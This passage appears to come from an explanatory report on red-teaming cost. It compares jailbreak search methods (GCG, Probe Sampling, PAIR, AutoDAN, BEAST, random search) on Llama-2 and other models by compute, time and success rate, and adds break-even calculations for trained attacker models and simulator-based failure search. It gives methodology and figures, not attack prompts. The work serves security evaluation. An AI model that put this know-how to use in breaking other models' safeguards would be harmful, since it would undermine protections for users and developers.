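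Zhao and colleagues tested 100 requests on Llama-2-7B, with GPT-2 as the draft model, and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success.

| Version | Seconds per step | Operations per step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9.2 | 202 trillion | 69% |
| GCG with simulated annealing | 2.7 | 51 trillion | 68% |
| Probe Sampling | 2.6 | 41 trillion | 81% |
| Probe Sampling with annealing | 1.6 | 32 trillion | 74% |

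The paper's headline speed-up of 5.6 times is in the last row. Probe Sampling alone is 3.5 times as fast as GCG, and annealing without a draft model is 3.4 times as fast. Annealing changes only how the search accepts candidates, so the annealed version probably used fewer operations because it tested fewer candidates. Smaller batches alone may therefore provide much of the saving. The draft model does seem to affect which prompts the search finds. In a separate comparison, success fell from 85% to 57% when Flan-T5 replaced GPT-2.

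Probe Sampling's advantage over GCG shrinks when both have the same compute. In *Claudini*, where each method had 10¹⁷ operations to force random target strings, Probe Sampling reached an average loss of 4.10 and GCG 4.43. On Llama-2-7B, the model for which Zhao and colleagues reported the larger speed-up, the losses were 4.12 and 4.15. Faster steps allowed more steps, but on that task the extra steps lowered the loss very little.

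### Converting queries into operations

To compare an attacker model's queries with GCG's steps, a tester has to count every model involved. For PAIR, the loop in which an attacker model rewrites prompts, the following token counts are assumptions:

| Part of one query | Parameters used per token | Tokens read and written | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | 13 billion | 1,800 | 47 trillion |
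| Target model | 7 billion | 250 | 3.5 trillion |
| Judge | 7 billion | 500 | 7 trillion |

Assuming two operations per parameter per token, one query takes about 57 trillion operations, and the target model accounts for only 6% of them. Twenty queries take about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. If each GCG candidate and its target phrase total 120 tokens, a full GCG run on the same target takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 380 times as many as the twenty queries, which take about as many as one and a third GCG steps.

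The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the attacker model reads and writes twice as many tokens because its record of earlier attempts is longer, a query takes 82% more computation. Published operation counts for a single method can also differ. The 202 trillion operations that Zhao and colleagues report for a GCG step are less than a quarter of what the formula gives for 512 candidates of 120 tokens. They may have used shorter texts or counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation.

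The ratio is different again for elapsed time. An attacker model writes its prompt one token at a time, and the target can't start until the prompt is complete. If the attacker writes 300 tokens per query, the target writes 150, and both work at 30 tokens per second, twenty queries take about five minutes. GCG takes 77 minutes, about 15 times as long. This ratio is much smaller than 380 because GCG runs its candidates in batches, which use the hardware well.

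For a commercial model of unknown size, a tester can't do the conversion and has to compare trials by price. Elapsed time is the only one of these units that also applies to driving simulators.

### Five attacks under one measure

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) counted operations for five attacks and held them all to the same standard of fluency. They built a table of how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of text, and used it to score every eight-token window in a prompt. A prompt passes if every window meets a likelihood threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. They then adapted each attack to propose only text that passes.

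The table shows average success rates over ten models, with 300 HarmBench requests and that benchmark's own judge.

| Attack | Search moves | No fluency limit | With fluency limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Random token changes inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided token swaps | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search over prompts, with a language model | 22% | 19% |
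| PAIR | Rewriting by an attacker model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Beam search over likely next tokens | 10% | 10% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that token search clearly outperforms attacks that use language models, even when the text has to look natural. The table supports this for success rates, but much of random search's lead probably comes from its template. Without the template, random search ranked far below GCG in *Claudini*.

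The attacks' compute was measured in the same unit, but they didn't use equal amounts because each kept its own stopping rule. Dividing compute by the success rate gives a different ranking. On Llama-2-7B without the fluency limit, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests and PAIR on 4%. If every request got a full run, the operation counts above imply that GCG used about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per success. PAIR used about 1.3 × 10¹⁷, or about a ninth as many, if each run had the 90-query budget that Chao and colleagues used. Random search used a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per request and succeeded on 90% of the first 50 requests, so it used roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ per success.

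PAIR's low number of queries per failure comes from the 4% of requests that were easy for it. A tester who needs a failure on one of the other 96% can't assume that nine times as many queries would find it, so comparisons have to report the success rate together with the number of queries per failure.

The fluency rule also changes how much computation the search needs. On those 50 requests, the table-based limit raised the median for random search to 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. When Boreiko and colleagues measured fluency with Llama-2-7B itself, the median rose to 2.3 × 10¹⁷, but the success rate was 62% under both limits. With a smaller budget, the second limit would have looked like a much stronger defence.

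### When a trained attacker pays for itself

The earlier break-even rule counted trials, but it can also be written in operations or seconds, which allows for trials with different prices. If training costs T, a failure costs c₀ without training, and a failure costs c₁ with the trained attacker, then training pays for itself after

$$m^*=\frac{T}{c_0-c_1}$$

failures.

SimFusion took 7.4 hours to collect the paired runs for training its classifier. In the braking scenario, search then took 44 seconds per failure, compared with 142 seconds in the detailed simulator alone. At that rate, the classifier saves time overall only after about 272 failures. One three-hour search found 247, so a tester would need to run a second search to break even. Rechecking failures in the detailed simulator takes additional time, which raises the break-even number somewhat.

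For a trained attacker model, the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose PAIR needs 100 queries per failure, at 57 trillion operations each. A trained attacker with 7 billion parameters needs no record of earlier attempts, so a query with a 100-token instruction and a 100-token prompt takes 13 trillion operations, including target and judge. It needs two queries per failure. Training uses 40,000 queries, and updating the weights adds 8.4 trillion operations per query:

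$$m^*=\frac{8.7\times10^{17}}{5.73\times10^{15}-0.03\times10^{15}}\approx 152$$

If the target is weak and PAIR needs only 10 queries per failure, the saving per failure is much smaller and the break-even point rises to about 1,600.

Suppose the tester needs 20 failures a day and the developers keep updating the target. The table shows the compute used between two updates with a trained attacker, as a share of what PAIR would use. In the last column, the tester already has an attacker and can adapt it with 5% of the compute originally used to train it.

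| Time between updates | Failures needed | Full retraining | Adapting for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 760% | 38% |
| 1 week | 140 | 109% | 6% |
| 30 days | 600 | 26% | 2% |
| 90 days | 1,800 | 9% | 1% |

If the attacker must be fully retrained whenever the target changes, training saves nothing unless the target stays unchanged for about eight days. If adapting the attacker takes only 5% as much effort as the original training, training still saves a lot even when the target is updated daily. The 5% is plausible for an attacker with varied prompts, since the fine-tuning that adapted Lee, Kim and colleagues' attacker took about 4% as long as its original training. It would be far too optimistic for an attacker that has learned only a single prompt.

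### Counting distinct failures

All these figures count repeated failures as new ones. Sorokin and colleagues also grouped failures by features such as speed and closest distance, and measured what share of the groups each method found. In the braking scenario, the surrogate found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but covered 11% of the groups, compared with 60%. In the lane-change scenario, it again found more than twice as many failures, but covered 55% of the groups, compared with 77%. The surrogate found failures more efficiently in both scenarios, but it found fewer kinds. SimFusion covered 94% of the groups in the braking scenario and 88% in the lane-change scenario.

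Repeated failures have little effect on the trained attacker's break-even point. Suppose every failure that PAIR finds is different but only one in twenty of the trained attacker's is. The trained attacker then needs 40 queries instead of two to find a distinct failure, but each query uses so few resources that the break-even point rises only from 152 to 167.

The calculation changes if the attacker stops finding new kinds of failure. An attacker that can produce only 100 distinct failures never reaches the break-even point, however many prompts it writes. One that keeps repeating a single prompt has used 8.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to find one failure, about 150 times as many as PAIR would have used.
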